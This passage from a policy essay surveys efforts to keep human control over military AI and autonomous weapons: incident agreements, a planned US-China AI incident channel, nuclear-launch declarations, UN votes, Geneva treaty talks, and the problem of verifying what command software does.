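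An *incident agreement* is meant to prevent the misreading. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed one another closely, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep well clear, use recognised signals and avoid mock attacks. It also banned shining searchlights on a ship's bridge, which is close to what had blinded the men on B-59 ten years earlier. The two navies met every year to review complaints. Because the agreement didn't limit the number or type of ships, neither side had to open its bases to inspectors. Each could see for itself how the other's captains behaved.

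Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in a 2021 report for CNAS, *AI and International Stability*. States would agree in advance how their unmanned ships and aircraft should behave near each other. Such rules matter more for drones than for crewed vessels, because a captain can improvise when he meets something strange. Drones might also follow the rules more reliably than captains. For example, A and B could agree that a drone flying below a certain speed and sending a particular radio signal is returning to base, and program both systems to let it go. B might fake the signal to get its drones closer, so the agreement would be safest if it relied on signals that leave a drone less able to attack, such as flying away from the border.

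The newest channel is between the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a line for AI safety at their Washington summit in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents and also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

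Many details of the planned US-China line are still missing. The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to be used mainly for events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or an accidental cyberattack on a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, says that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear command. Neither government has said that the line will cover military command systems. If A and B had such a line, the hardest part would be defining "serious", because no single reply in their exchange looks serious compared with the one before it.

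### Declarations and laws on nuclear launch

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. But the agreement's wording does not rule out AI in early warning, where false alarms begin.

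American law on AI and nuclear weapons is also narrow. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred the government from spending money on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 instead sets no penalty and only declares it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use.

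Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Bessent, who said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported Xi as saying more generally that AI must always remain under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

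Bessent's formula would be the only one of these to cover conventional fighting, but the words "major" and "involved" are weak. A reply by six drones is hardly a "major" operation, and neither is one by seven, so A's system could reach the 192 drones of the 20th reply without any single step that clearly needed a person. Pressing a button every 30 seconds would be enough to make a colonel "involved".

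### The votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly has voted on both nuclear command and autonomous weapons. The December 2025 figures come from United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The October 2026 figures are for a vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee and come from Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

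| Date | Subject | For | Against | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Human control of nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea |
| December 2025 | Further talks on AI in the military | 167 | 5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |
| October 2026 | Negotiating rules on autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |

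The first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command isn't binding, but it demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish national policies saying so, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

States may have voted against that resolution for reasons other than support for automated launch. The United States, Britain and France had already pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. The resolution, in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), opens by reaffirming that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. States that rely on nuclear deterrence tend to dislike such language, which may explain some of the opposition. India told the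 disarmament committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, while acknowledging that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

Voluntary pledges have lost support as well. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final document, and the United States and China did not (Hiebert, 2026, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*). More than 60 countries, including the United States, had signed the previous summit's document in Seoul in 2024.

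### Two more years in Geneva

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but left its legal form open, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

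The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. About 100 countries had wanted rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Russia's objections over procedure had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

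Nakamitsu has a point, because the states have agreed to draft something after more than ten years of discussion. But the two years end in late 2028, about a year after the planned American Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start work.

Even a strict treaty might not cover A's and B's command systems, because the proposed rules concern weapons that select their own targets, and the nuclear resolutions and declarations apply only at the nuclear level. Apart from the general laws of war, almost nothing states had agreed by the end of 2026 deals with the software that decides how large the next strike should be.

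### Why some states resist, and what they could check

The United States objects partly to the idea of global rules. The US delegation said the 2025 resolution on military AI could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Washington also believes it is ahead and wants to stay there. Trump gave this reason in September for his reluctance to add new guardrails, according to The Straits Times.

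China has been more willing to endorse human control in general terms, but it distrusts limits proposed by Washington. When the two governments held talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned to American export controls, the Los Angeles Times reports. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees an American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". In 2023, when Russia was at war and using unmanned weapons every day, a Russian diplomat said that many delegations' priority was human control, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different" (quoted by Hiebert).

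Even if these governments trusted the idea, they couldn't tell whether the others were complying. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Software emits nothing that inspectors could measure in this way. Researchers are trying to predict what a neural network will do by studying its internals, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even older arms control is in trouble, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026.

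If A promised B that its system would inflict only 80 percent as much damage as it measured, B could ask to test the system with simulated attacks. But A's engineers could change the setting afterwards, and even if they didn't, B would learn how to defeat the system from any test thorough enough to reassure it.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with *confidence-building measures*, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. A and B could exchange lists of the bases they regard as nuclear, or announce exercises in advance. They could also choose limits that can be observed from outside the software. For example, A could move its drones too far back to reach the border. B could check this by satellite, which it couldn't do for a multiplier in the software, and would have hours of warning if the drones returned.
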